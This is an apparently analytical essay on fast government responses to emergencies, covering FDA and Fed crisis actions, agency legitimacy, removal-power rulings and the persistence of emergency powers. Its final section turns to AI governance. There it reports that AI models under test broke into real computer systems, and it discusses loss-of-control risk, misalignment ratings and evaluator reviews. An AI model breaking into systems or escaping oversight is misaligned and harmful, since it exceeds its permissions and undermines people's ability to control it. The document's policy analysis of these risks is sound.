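A few cases can show that a shock is not necessary and that a shock with a clear goal does not guarantee success, but they cannot show how much a shock improves the odds. If governments responded quickly to 20 of 100 sudden shocks and 40 of 1,000 slow-developing problems, a shock would make a fast response five times as likely, yet two-thirds of fast responses would happen without one. To estimate the real figures, researchers would have to count the shocks that did not lead to a fast response. Even in the emergency of September 2008, the House rejected the first bank rescue bill.

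### Mistakes made in a hurry

The FDA's handling of other Covid tests shows how urgency can lower standards. Developers had trouble getting samples from patients, so the agency authorised 59 tests using evidence from artificial samples, made by adding viral material to ordinary specimens. On 16 March it let companies sell antibody tests, which detect past infection, without FDA review, provided they had checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, some of them unreliable. On 4 May the FDA told their makers to apply for authorisation within ten working days of notifying the agency.

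Also on 16 March, the FDA let makers of diagnostic tests start selling before they applied for authorisation, but few did. One developer said insurers would not pay for an unauthorised test, and authorisation also brought protection from lawsuits. These companies therefore had reasons to seek review before selling, even though the FDA did not require it. Stricter rules would have meant fewer tests in March, when the country badly needed them, so the lower quality does not by itself prove the FDA chose wrongly.

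The CDC's decision to ship kits before finishing its checks is harder to defend. Labs waited 18 days from the first fault reports to the corrected kits. If two more days of checks would have caught the fault, they were worth doing even if the chance of a fault was only one in nine. The crisis was only part of the cause, because in the calm years before it the CDC had not required its laboratories to adopt the quality system that might have prevented the mistake.

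## The legitimacy of fast decisions by unelected agencies

Unelected officials made many of the fastest decisions of 2008 and 2020. Some worked for independent agencies, whose decisions elected politicians cannot directly order. Independence can save time in a crisis because the agency doesn't have to wait for a vote. In 2008, the Fed was already supporting money market funds a week before the House rejected the first bank rescue bill.

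Emergency decisions also determine who gains and who loses. The rescue of AIG let Goldman Sachs and other banks collect in full on contracts that might have paid much less in a bankruptcy. In April 2020 the Fed offered to buy debt from cities with more than a million residents. Aaron Klein and Camille Busette of the Brookings Institution pointed out that this excluded all 35 of the cities with the highest share of Black residents. The Fed lowered the limit to 250,000 later that month. Both limits were reasonable attempts to keep the programme manageable, but no voter or legislator had chosen either.

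### Results, elections and procedure

A decision is legitimate if people accept that those who made it had the right to do so, even when they dislike the outcome. Political scientists who study the European Union distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf separated output legitimacy, which comes from good results, from input legitimacy, which comes from voters through the people they elect. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from fair and open procedure.

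An institution can achieve good results, answer to voters, or follow a fair and open process without doing all three. The Fed's emergency loans of 2008 made a profit, but their democratic authority came from an old statute, and the Fed kept many borrowers' names secret. The order that took Anthropic's models offline came from a minister who answered to an elected president, but he gave the company no reasons and no hearing.

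Good results alone are a weak defence of emergency action, because by that standard a reckless loan would be legitimate whenever the borrower happened to recover.

### What Tucker would delegate

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers which powers a democracy can properly give to an independent agency. He argues that independence is mainly useful for keeping a promise that politicians would be tempted to break. For example, a government that has promised stable prices may want lower interest rates before an election.

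The table applies Tucker's main conditions to ordinary interest-rate decisions and to two of the Fed's programmes from 2020. He also requires a legislature that can oversee the agency.

| Condition | Setting interest rates | Buying corporate bonds | Buying state and city debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators can set a goal and check it | Mostly | Partly; "working markets" is hard to measure | Partly |
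| The public's preferences are stable | Mostly | Unclear | No; voters disagree about helping indebted states |
| Politicians would be tempted to break a promise | Yes | Yes, to help favoured firms | Yes, to help favoured places |
| Experts expect the tools to work | Mostly | Untested at the Fed | Untested at the Fed |
| The agency makes no major choices about who gains | Mostly; the effects are broad | Doubtful | No |

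Buying city debt raised the most serious legitimacy problem, because the Fed had to choose which elected governments could borrow and at what price. Buying corporate bonds raised a milder version of it. On 9 April 2020 the Fed extended its programme to companies that had lost their investment-grade rating since 22 March, but not to those that had lost it a few days earlier. In June the Fed began buying individual bonds according to a broad index, which at least stopped officials from picking companies one by one.

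Tucker does not rule out central banks helping in such cases, but he wants the law to specify in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limit of its mandate, with elected politicians deciding whether to extend it. He also proposes that governments set out beforehand which assets a central bank may buy and how much risk it may take. Britain did something similar in January 2009, when the finance minister authorised the Bank of England to buy up to £50 billion of private assets and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses.

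### Whether emergency lending is really spending

Critics of the Fed argue that much of its emergency lending is fiscal policy, meaning decisions about taxing and spending, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Marvin Goodfriend, a longtime Richmond Fed economist, argued that buying Treasury bonds mostly changes the form of the government's debt, while lending to a company has the same effect as if the Treasury had borrowed the money and lent it to that company.

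The Fed normally pays its profits to the Treasury. Suppose it lends $10 billion to a company that repays only $8 billion. The Treasury then receives $2 billion less, as though Congress had given the company a $2 billion grant. Even a loan that the company repays in full can be a subsidy if private lenders would have charged more for the risk.

The main reply is that Congress authorised the lending in advance and can review it afterwards. This defence is strong for the 2020 programmes. The CARES Act set aside $454 billion mainly to absorb losses on Fed lending, and the Senate passed it by 96 votes to 0. The Treasury Secretary also had to approve each programme. The defence is weaker for 2008, because nobody in Congress had voted on anything like the AIG loan.

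Still, the CARES Act mostly set the amount of money and the broad purpose. The Fed and the Treasury decided who could get help by choosing which city sizes and credit ratings qualified. A later review can change the rules for the next crisis, as the Dodd-Frank Act did, but it can't do much for a firm that failed because it didn't qualify.

### The dispute over closing the programmes

Elected politicians took back some of the Fed's power at the end of 2020. On 19 November, about two weeks after President Trump lost the election, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, that he would let five programmes expire on 31 December: the two corporate bond facilities, the Main Street loans, the purchases of state and city debt, and the support for asset-backed securities. He also asked the Fed to return about $429 billion of unused money.

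The Fed publicly disagreed and said it would prefer to keep all its programmes as a backstop for a vulnerable economy. Mnuchin replied that Congress had intended the programmes to end that year and that markets had recovered. His opponents thought the CARES Act's deadline stopped the Treasury from committing new money but let the Fed go on lending with money already committed. Powell agreed the next day to return the funds, so no court decided which reading was right.

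In December Senator Pat Toomey tried to go further by barring the Fed from starting similar programmes without Congress's approval. He argued that emergency lending should not become a permanent substitute for spending decisions by Congress. Democrats said this would limit the incoming Biden administration's ability to respond to a future crisis, and Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, urged Congress to leave the Fed's older emergency powers intact. The narrower compromise took back the money and stopped the Fed from reopening four of the five programmes, but it didn't ban new ones merely for being similar.

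This gave the closure a firmer democratic basis than the letter from Mnuchin, an outgoing president's Treasury secretary. But the clause was a small part of a spending and relief bill worth over $2 trillion, and most members of Congress had little chance to consider it separately.

### The lawsuit over the names of borrowers

Congress and the public cannot review loans they know nothing about. In May 2008 Mark Pittman, a reporter at Bloomberg News, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the Fed which banks had borrowed from it, how much, and against what collateral. The Fed refused, and Bloomberg sued in November.

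The Fed argued that naming a borrower would make it look weak and could start a run. Its legal argument was that the Act protects confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from someone else. Bloomberg replied that the public had a right to know who was borrowing its money.

A federal judge ruled for Bloomberg in August 2009, and an appeals court agreed in March 2010. The appeals judges reasoned that the Fed had created the details of its loans itself by lending, rather than obtaining them from the banks. They said the Fed should ask Congress to change the law if it thought secrecy served the country better. A group of large banks appealed, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2011. Ten days later the Fed released about 29,000 pages, which showed that Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, had borrowed as much as $33.5 billion.

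The release did not cause a run, but this is only weak evidence against the Fed's warning, since many of the loans were more than two years old. Congress had meanwhile settled on delayed publication. Dodd-Frank requires the Fed to name borrowers from an emergency programme within a year of the programme's closing, and borrowers from its ordinary discount window after about two years. In 2020, the Fed published borrowers' names every month for the programmes that used CARES Act money.

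### European courts and central-bank bond buying

In Europe, critics took the argument about unauthorised fiscal policy to court. EU treaties forbid the European Central Bank (ECB) from lending directly to governments and leave economic policy mostly to the member states. In September 2012 the ECB announced a scheme to buy bonds of troubled euro-area countries from investors. Peter Gauweiler, a conservative German politician, and thousands of other Germans challenged it in Germany's Constitutional Court. They argued that the scheme was economic policy and a way around the lending ban, and that German taxpayers might have to bear losses their parliament had never voted on.

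The ECB argued that fear of a euro break-up had pushed interest rates in some countries far from its own, so it needed to buy bonds for monetary policy to work. The German judges thought the complainants were probably right, but they referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which their court had never done before. That court upheld the scheme in June 2015, on condition that governments could not count on the ECB to buy their new bonds. The German court accepted this a year later, almost four years after the announcement.

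In 2015 the ECB began buying government bonds across the euro area to raise inflation, and it eventually bought more than €2 trillion of them. In December 2018 the Court of Justice upheld these purchases too. But on 5 May 2020 the German court ruled by seven votes to one that the EU court's reasoning was "simply not comprehensible" and did not bind Germany. It objected that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the benefits against side effects such as losses for savers and higher house prices. Unless the ECB provided such an assessment within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part. The court did not find that the ECB had financed governments illegally.

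The German government and parliament received documents from the ECB that summer and said they were satisfied. The purchases continued, so the judgment had mostly required the ECB to justify them better. It still caused a serious constitutional dispute, because if each country's courts could overrule the Court of Justice, EU law would differ between countries. The European Commission began legal action against Germany in 2021 and dropped it that December, after Germany promised to respect the primacy of EU law.

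### The president's power to remove agency heads

US courts have recently considered the more basic question of whether an agency's leaders can be independent of the president at all. Many agencies have relied on laws that let a president remove their heads only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld one of these laws in 1935 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

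In May 2025 the Court let President Trump keep two officials out of office while they challenged their removal from boards that handle employment disputes. The unsigned order, quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025), set the Fed apart as "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan called this "a bespoke Federal Reserve exception", according to Banking Dive, and thought the Court could have reassured markets more simply by following the 1935 case.

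The Court overruled that case on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. The dissenting justices listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one of these commissions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

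On the same day, the Supreme Court made an exception for the Fed. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continues. The majority held that a president needs a substantial reason to remove a governor and must first explain the evidence and let the governor respond. It based the exception on the country's first national banks, which the founders had also protected from political control.

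Justice Clarence Thomas replied that those early banks did not set monetary policy, regulate other banks or rescue them. He also argued against independence on democratic grounds, since officials who don't answer to the president don't answer to the voters either. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* suggests that the majority had really made a policy judgment about the danger of political control over monetary policy. That seems right, and it leaves the exception with a narrow basis, although Brookings expects the five votes to hold.

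The president has continued his effort against Cook, setting up a committee in October 2026 to investigate her, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports that the committee's hearing, first planned for November, is now due on 14 December. Cook has declined to attend and considers the outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

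### What the rulings mean in a crisis

The Fed's emergency lending is probably safe for now. The majority in *Cook* did not rule on it specifically, but it upheld the Fed "as currently structured" and listed the lack of a lender of last resort as one cause of the damage in nineteenth-century panics. It also warned that the exception might not cover new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy, so Congress takes a risk if it gives the Fed a new emergency job. Brookings, for example, asks whether governors could lose their protection if the Fed were given the power to regulate hedge funds.

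The president has a veto over emergency lending through the Treasury Secretary, but he cannot order the Fed to lend. If he could also remove governors at will, he could replace those who refused to lend. The Fed could still act as quickly, but a company's chance of a loan might depend on its relations with the White House. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that the Court did not say whether the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks, who take turns voting on interest rates, have any protection from removal.

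At other agencies, a president can now overrule a commission during an emergency by replacing its members. This could save time if the commission is being too cautious, but it removes a safeguard if the commission is right. Officials can still resist without legal protection from dismissal. In 2020, the president could have dismissed the head of the FDA at any time, yet the agency kept its vaccine safety standard despite White House objections.

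### Do accountability rules slow agencies down?

| Device | Example | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by an elected government | Treasury Secretary approves Fed emergency programmes | No visible delay in March 2020 |
| Special majority | Five Fed governors must agree | Little, because the law has an exception for urgent cases |
| Reports and audits | Fed reports to Congress within seven days | None at the start, since they follow the decision |
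| Publishing names | Fed names its borrowers | May discourage borrowers |
| Expiry dates | CARES Act programmes | None at the start, but may end help too early |
| Court review | ECB bond purchases | Purchases continued during the cases |

The Fed's record before and after 2008 is the best evidence that these rules need not cause delay. After 2008 Congress added requirements for Treasury approval, faster reports and the publication of names, yet the Fed still announced its revived programmes within days in March 2020. It could copy the old designs, so the new rules may have caused some delay, but any delay was small. The special majority requirement has also proved flexible. In March 2008 four governors approved the loan to Bear Stearns without the fifth, who was travelling.

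Publicity is more likely to make borrowers hesitate than to slow the agency. Economists who studied banks' bids for Fed loans in 2007 and 2008 found that many paid roughly 0.4 percentage points more to avoid the discount window, even though the Fed kept its borrowers' names secret. During the Depression, newspapers published the names of some banks that had borrowed from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Sriya Anbil, a Fed economist, found that these banks lost more deposits than borrowers whose names stayed secret. Delaying publication avoids much of this harm, but voters may then learn who got the money only after the next election.

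Courts may slow an agency before anyone sues over a particular decision. The ECB announced its large bond purchases on 22 January 2015, six years after the Fed began its own. Eight days earlier, an adviser to the Court of Justice had published an opinion largely favourable to the ECB's 2012 bond-buying scheme. Legal doubt was probably one reason for the long wait, but the ECB's governors had also disagreed about whether the purchases were wise.

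Where commissioners have lost their protection from removal, Congress could require a quorum, or a majority large enough to need votes from both parties, before a commission can act. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency or prevent it from acting. A president could also block decisions by removing members and leaving their seats empty.

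## What happens to emergency powers and agencies afterwards

The agency that organised American science during the Second World War closed at the end of 1947. The national emergency that President Carter declared over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979 is still in force, although the hostages came home in January 1981. President Trump extended it for another year on 3 November 2026, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) states that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized".

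### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known explanation of why emergency measures persist. He argued that government powers grow in a crisis and do not fully shrink afterwards, a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

In Higgs's account, the public first demands government action. Officials prefer measures whose cost voters cannot easily see, so a government at war may conscript soldiers and fix prices instead of raising taxes enough to pay market rates. The new measures need offices and staff, and the people who benefit from them want them to continue. Courts that approve a measure in one emergency set a precedent for the next. People also get used to what the government is doing and resist less the next time. The Mercatus Center stresses this last part of the theory, that a crisis is not enough by itself and ideology matters both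 during and after the emergency.

Econlib (2014) quotes an objection from another economist, Tyler Cowen, who concludes that most of the growth in government would probably have happened without war. He notes that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing well before 1914. This is a good argument against crises as the main cause of big government, but it doesn't show that emergency measures go away, since a government can grow for several reasons at once.

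Data on the size of the US government give the ratchet only mixed support. Federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of the economy in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, then fell back to about 11 per cent in 1948, before the Korean War pushed it up again. The Independent Institute, where Higgs is a senior fellow, counts 1.9 million federal employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024. The population more than doubled over those years, so the number of federal employees per 1,000 people fell from about 13 to 9, though these figures leave out contractors.

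Higgs thinks the right measure is how much the government has the authority to decide, not how much it spends, because a price control costs the Treasury very little. That seems right, and it means an agency can close while the powers it used survive.

### Three bodies that closed

| Body | When it ended | What it handed on |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) | 31 December 1947 | Unfinished medical contracts, to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
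| War Production Board | 3 November 1945 | Remaining controls, to a Civilian Production Administration that lasted until late 1946 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Renamed in early 2021; the Defense Department left on 31 December 2021 | Vaccine contracts and distribution, to the health department |

All three organizations had a job that visibly ended, and many of their people had jobs elsewhere. OSRD's scientists mostly worked for universities, the War Production Board had borrowed executives from industry, and Warp Speed's officers belonged to the Army. Vannevar Bush had wanted OSRD to close when the war ended. An agency with its own career staff would have had more reason to look for a new mission.

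But much of OSRD's work continued elsewhere. The Navy opened the Office of Naval Research in 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project in January 1947, and Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950. The federal government had paid for very little university research before the war, and it never returned to that level. This is the kind of ratchet Higgs describes, although most people would count it among OSRD's successes.

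The War Production Board's powers disappeared, but the Defense Production Act restored priority ratings in 1950, and officials brought back the Controlled Materials Plan in 1951. They could do this quickly because the rules were already written and many of the people who had administered them were still working. Warp Speed left less behind, partly because later governments cut the vaccine research it had drawn on.

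### Emergencies that presidents renew

Congress has tried once before to clear out old emergencies. In 1973 a Senate committee found four still in effect, according to Little, writing for History.com. The oldest was the bank emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. To find out which powers these declarations activated, the committee's staff used the only searchable database of federal law, at an Air Force facility in Colorado, and found more than 470 emergency provisions, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

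The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended those four emergencies and made new ones expire after a year unless the president renewed them, but presidents have kept renewing them. On 5 November 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, counted 51 in force, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). One is the emergency President Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, quotes the official reason for renewing it, that "the terrorist threat continues".

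The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 declarations up to June 2026 and what became of them. Presidents formally ended about 30, in several cases because a newer declaration covered the same subject. Five seem to have lapsed because nobody renewed them, including the one for the 2009 influenza pandemic. Congress ended one, the Covid-19 emergency, on 10 April 2023 through a resolution that President Biden opposed but signed. He had planned to end the emergency a month later.

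The one-year limit has ended a few emergencies that presidents had stopped caring about, but the effect may not last. A May 2020 declaration about foreign equipment in the power grid was among the five that lapsed, and in August 2026 the president declared a new emergency on the same subject in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

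The number of emergency declarations, 51, is less alarming than it looks, because most of them exist mainly to support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals. Congress would probably approve many of these sanctions if asked, and ending a declaration could release frozen property that the government still wants to hold. The problem is that Congress has not had to vote on the sanctions, some of which are now decades old.

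Emergency powers can also replace an ordinary law that has expired, as happened with US export controls. Congress wrote the old export-control act with an expiry date and repeatedly failed to renew it on time. Each time, the president declared an emergency and kept the rules in force. From 1990 until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, the controls rested on such declarations for all but about two years. In August 2025, President Trump again renewed the last of these declarations, made in 2001. The expiry date was supposed to make Congress reconsider the controls, but Congress could let the act expire without losing them because the president could continue them under emergency powers.

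Easy renewal may also encourage new uses. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) looks at presidential orders that mention an emergency but do not rely on the economic powers act behind most sanctions. President Trump issued about as many of these in the first year of his second term as any other president since 2000 had issued in four or eight years. Higgs's theory would predict something like this, as each use makes the next seem more normal. But habit doesn't explain why the change came so suddenly, since the same law had been in force for almost fifty years and Diamond notes that earlier presidents mostly kept these powers for real crises.

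### What outlasted Covid-19

Some Covid emergency powers outlasted both the national emergency, which ended in April 2023, and the separate public health emergency, which ended in May 2023. The FDA could still authorise unapproved Covid products under a separate declaration. The government did not withdraw the last emergency authorisations for Covid vaccines until August 2025, 27 months after the public health emergency ended.

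The delay had a practical reason, since ending every authorisation with the emergency would have made hundreds of tests illegal to sell overnight, although they worked as well as before. A gradual end makes sense for products, but it is harder to see why manufacturers need protection from lawsuits until the end of 2029, more than six years after the emergency ended.

The Federal Reserve's two kinds of crisis measure ended very differently. It closed all the emergency lending programmes of 2008 and 2020 to new loans, and most of the loans have been repaid. Its holdings of bonds shrank much less. A simple way to measure this is the share of the increase that remained:

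share retained = (after − before) ÷ (peak − before)

| | Before | Peak | After | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed assets, 2008 crisis | $0.9 trillion (August 2008) | $4.5 trillion (early 2015) | $3.8 trillion (August 2019) | 81% |
| Fed assets, 2020 crisis | $4.2 trillion (February 2020) | $9.0 trillion (April 2022) | $6.5 trillion (December 2025) | 48% |

These figures somewhat overstate the ratchet, because the economy has grown and the public holds far more banknotes than in 2008, which a central bank needs assets to match. But the Fed also decided in 2019 to keep supplying banks with plentiful reserves, which requires a permanently large balance sheet. It had learned during the crisis that it could control interest rates this way, and it preferred the new method. The lending programmes ended naturally as borrowers repaid, but nothing similar made the Fed sell its bonds.

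### Emergencies and democratic decline

Some governments use emergencies to weaken democracy. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The version published in 2021 raised this to 75 per cent. If a democracy normally had a 5 per cent chance of eroding in a given year, for example, an emergency would raise the chance to between 8 and 9 per cent, so most emergencies would still not lead to erosion.

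The title's comparison with a fever is apt because a state of emergency, like a fever, can be a symptom as well as a danger. A war or a violent uprising may cause both the emergency declaration and the democratic decline, and a leader who already wants more power has a reason to declare an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid decline from 2010, although people often cite the country as a case of pandemic abuse. In 2020, parliament gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán the power to rule by decree with no end date. He gave that power up within three months, but parliament passed rules that made the next emergency easier to declare, and in 2022 he declared another over the war in Ukraine.

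*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* finds that 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about one in seven, violated the country's own constitution. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Leaders may ignore a requirement that they find too slow. Another possible explanation is that more requirements simply give a government more to break, in which case the extra vote may still do some good.

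Research on the pandemic found many violations but less lasting damage than people had feared. In October 2020 Freedom House reported that democracy and human rights had worsened in 80 countries since the outbreak began. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden scored the emergency measures of 144 countries for violations such as missing time limits, limits on the legislature and restrictions on the media. Governments that broke these standards did not have lower death rates. V-Dem also found that most democracies had acted responsibly, and that the pandemic's direct effect on its worldwide measures of democracy in 2020 was small. A pandemic is a favourable test, though, because it ends, and voters in most countries were keen to end the restrictions.

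### US states that cut powers back

After 2020, many US states reduced public health powers instead of expanding them. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened these powers, according to a count by Kaiser Health News.

Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the governor's Covid emergency in June 2020, but the state supreme court ruled that he could veto the resolution. Congress has had the same problem since a US Supreme Court ruling in 1983. Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, points out that Congress responded by removing its own veto from the affected statutes, without taking back the powers the veto was meant to control. Pennsylvania's lawmakers instead put constitutional amendments to the voters, who narrowly approved them in May 2021. An emergency now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one sooner without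 the governor's agreement. The governor also cannot declare a new emergency on much the same facts.

Kentucky's legislature overrode the governor's veto to limit many emergency orders to 30 days, and the state supreme court let the law take effect in August 2021. In September, lawmakers extended the state of emergency but cancelled the statewide mask requirement in schools, so they were at least distinguishing between measures. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 emergency law in October 2020, and the legislature repealed it the next year through a citizens' petition that the governor could not veto. Ohio's Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor to give itself the power to cancel health orders.

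These laws fall into two groups that deserve different judgments. Time limits don't restrict the initial response but require a vote later. Bans on mask or quarantine orders rule out those measures from the start, even if the next disease is far deadlier than Covid. Some states now have weaker health powers than in 2019, having chosen the new limits in response to one disease while people were still angry about it.

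### Which limits end a power

| Rule | Who must act to keep the power | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly expiry with executive renewal | The president | National Emergencies Act | 51 emergencies in force |
| Scheduled review | Nobody | Six-monthly votes required of Congress | Congress has almost never held them |
| Sunset clause in a statute | The legislature, by passing a new law | Defense Production Act | Four of seven titles lapsed in 1953; at least 53 renewals since 1950 |
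| Short expiry without legislative approval | The legislature, by a vote | Pennsylvania's 21-day limit | Opioid emergency of 2018 ended in August 2021 |

A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless it is renewed, works best when someone other than the power's user has to renew it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had both a two-year sunset and a scheduled review, so the two can be compared within one law. Every six months, MPs had to vote on whether to keep all of the Act's temporary powers or none of them. They voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. No vote ended any of the powers, though the prospect of one may have encouraged ministers to drop some early. Most of the rest expired under the sunset clause in March 2022.

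Sunset clauses can take a long time to work. Three of the surveillance powers that Congress passed or expanded after the 2001 attacks were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing them, but the deadlines gave opponents repeated chances to win changes, and in 2015 Congress stopped the government's bulk collection of phone records. The three powers lapsed in March 2020, owing as much to deadlock between the two chambers as to any decision that they were unnecessary. Deadlock can end a useful power just as easily. The Defense Production Act's lapse in late 2025 interrupted new priority contracts, although few members of Congress wanted the act to end.

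Requiring early legislative approval seems to be the strongest limit, but there are few cases, mostly from states where the legislature and governor were already opponents. A legislature that supports the governor may approve every extension. The rule doesn't seem to prevent quick action. When part of Interstate 95 collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, Pennsylvania's governor declared an emergency under the new 21-day limit, and crews reopened the road in 12 days.

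*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urges Congress to adopt limits of this kind. EconoTimes reports that Somin and fellow legal scholar Joshua Braver would let a national emergency last 10 to 14 days unless Congress passed a law to continue it. The Brennan Center prefers 30 days. The longer limit looks safer, because a divided Congress could fail to agree within 14 days, and even the bank rescue of 2008 took two weeks. A House committee unanimously approved a bill with a 30-day limit in 2024, but The Preamble notes that the full House never voted on it.

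## Whether the same conditions could hold for AI governance

Officials in 1942 and 2020 mostly wanted companies to make something and paid them to do it, whereas officials worried about an AI model usually want its developer to hold something back. This difference matters a lot for some of the conditions that allowed fast action and very little for others.

### Legal authority

US officials can act against an AI model within hours, as the export order of June 2026 showed, and they may have other legal powers. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act might let a president block a big developer's dealings with its foreign customers. Vaccine regulators started with less legal authority, since Congress had to write a new emergency law for them.

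But none of these laws sets out what an official must find before stopping a model. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, but no coherent standard for using it. The laws governing the Fed and the FDA list the findings they need. Without such a list, a company can't tell what will get its model shut down, and judges may later decide that the law never covered the order, as they did with the tariffs.

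Newer rules do more to inform officials about incidents than to help them respond. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

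### Measuring the danger

In 2020 the FDA could tell vaccine makers that a vaccine should cut cases by at least 50 per cent, and a trial could show whether it did. Testers can do something similar for an AI model's narrower skills. Zhang and colleagues describe a government-affiliated Chinese institute that evaluated fifteen code-writing models and rated two as high risk. The institute was concerned, among other things, about how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models.

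Nobody has an equivalent test for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes or resists the people responsible for it. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that calling the science "nascent" is generous. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 illustrates how far measurement has come. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters.

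In October the nonprofit evaluator METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, a reason that would no longer apply once capabilities increased sufficiently. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

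The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

METR had much more access for two further assessments in November, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

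An early-warning threshold is useful in an emergency only if people can agree that a model has crossed it. That is becoming harder because the best models now score close to the maximum on many tests. METR's researchers titled their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). AI governance meets this condition much less well than vaccine regulation did in 2020. It is closer to the early talks on the ozone layer, when negotiators had to act before scientists had confirmed the cause.

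### A shock and a shared goal

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test broke into real computer systems, which could reasonably count as a shock. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted companies to pause development. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous models.

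Four months later the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-ins alarmed specialists, but most voters had lost nothing in them, so members of Congress could put off a decision with few consequences. In March 2020, by contrast, Congress passed the CARES Act within weeks.

Leaders at least describe the goal in similar words. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek an international compact on this when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping asked for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI controllable.

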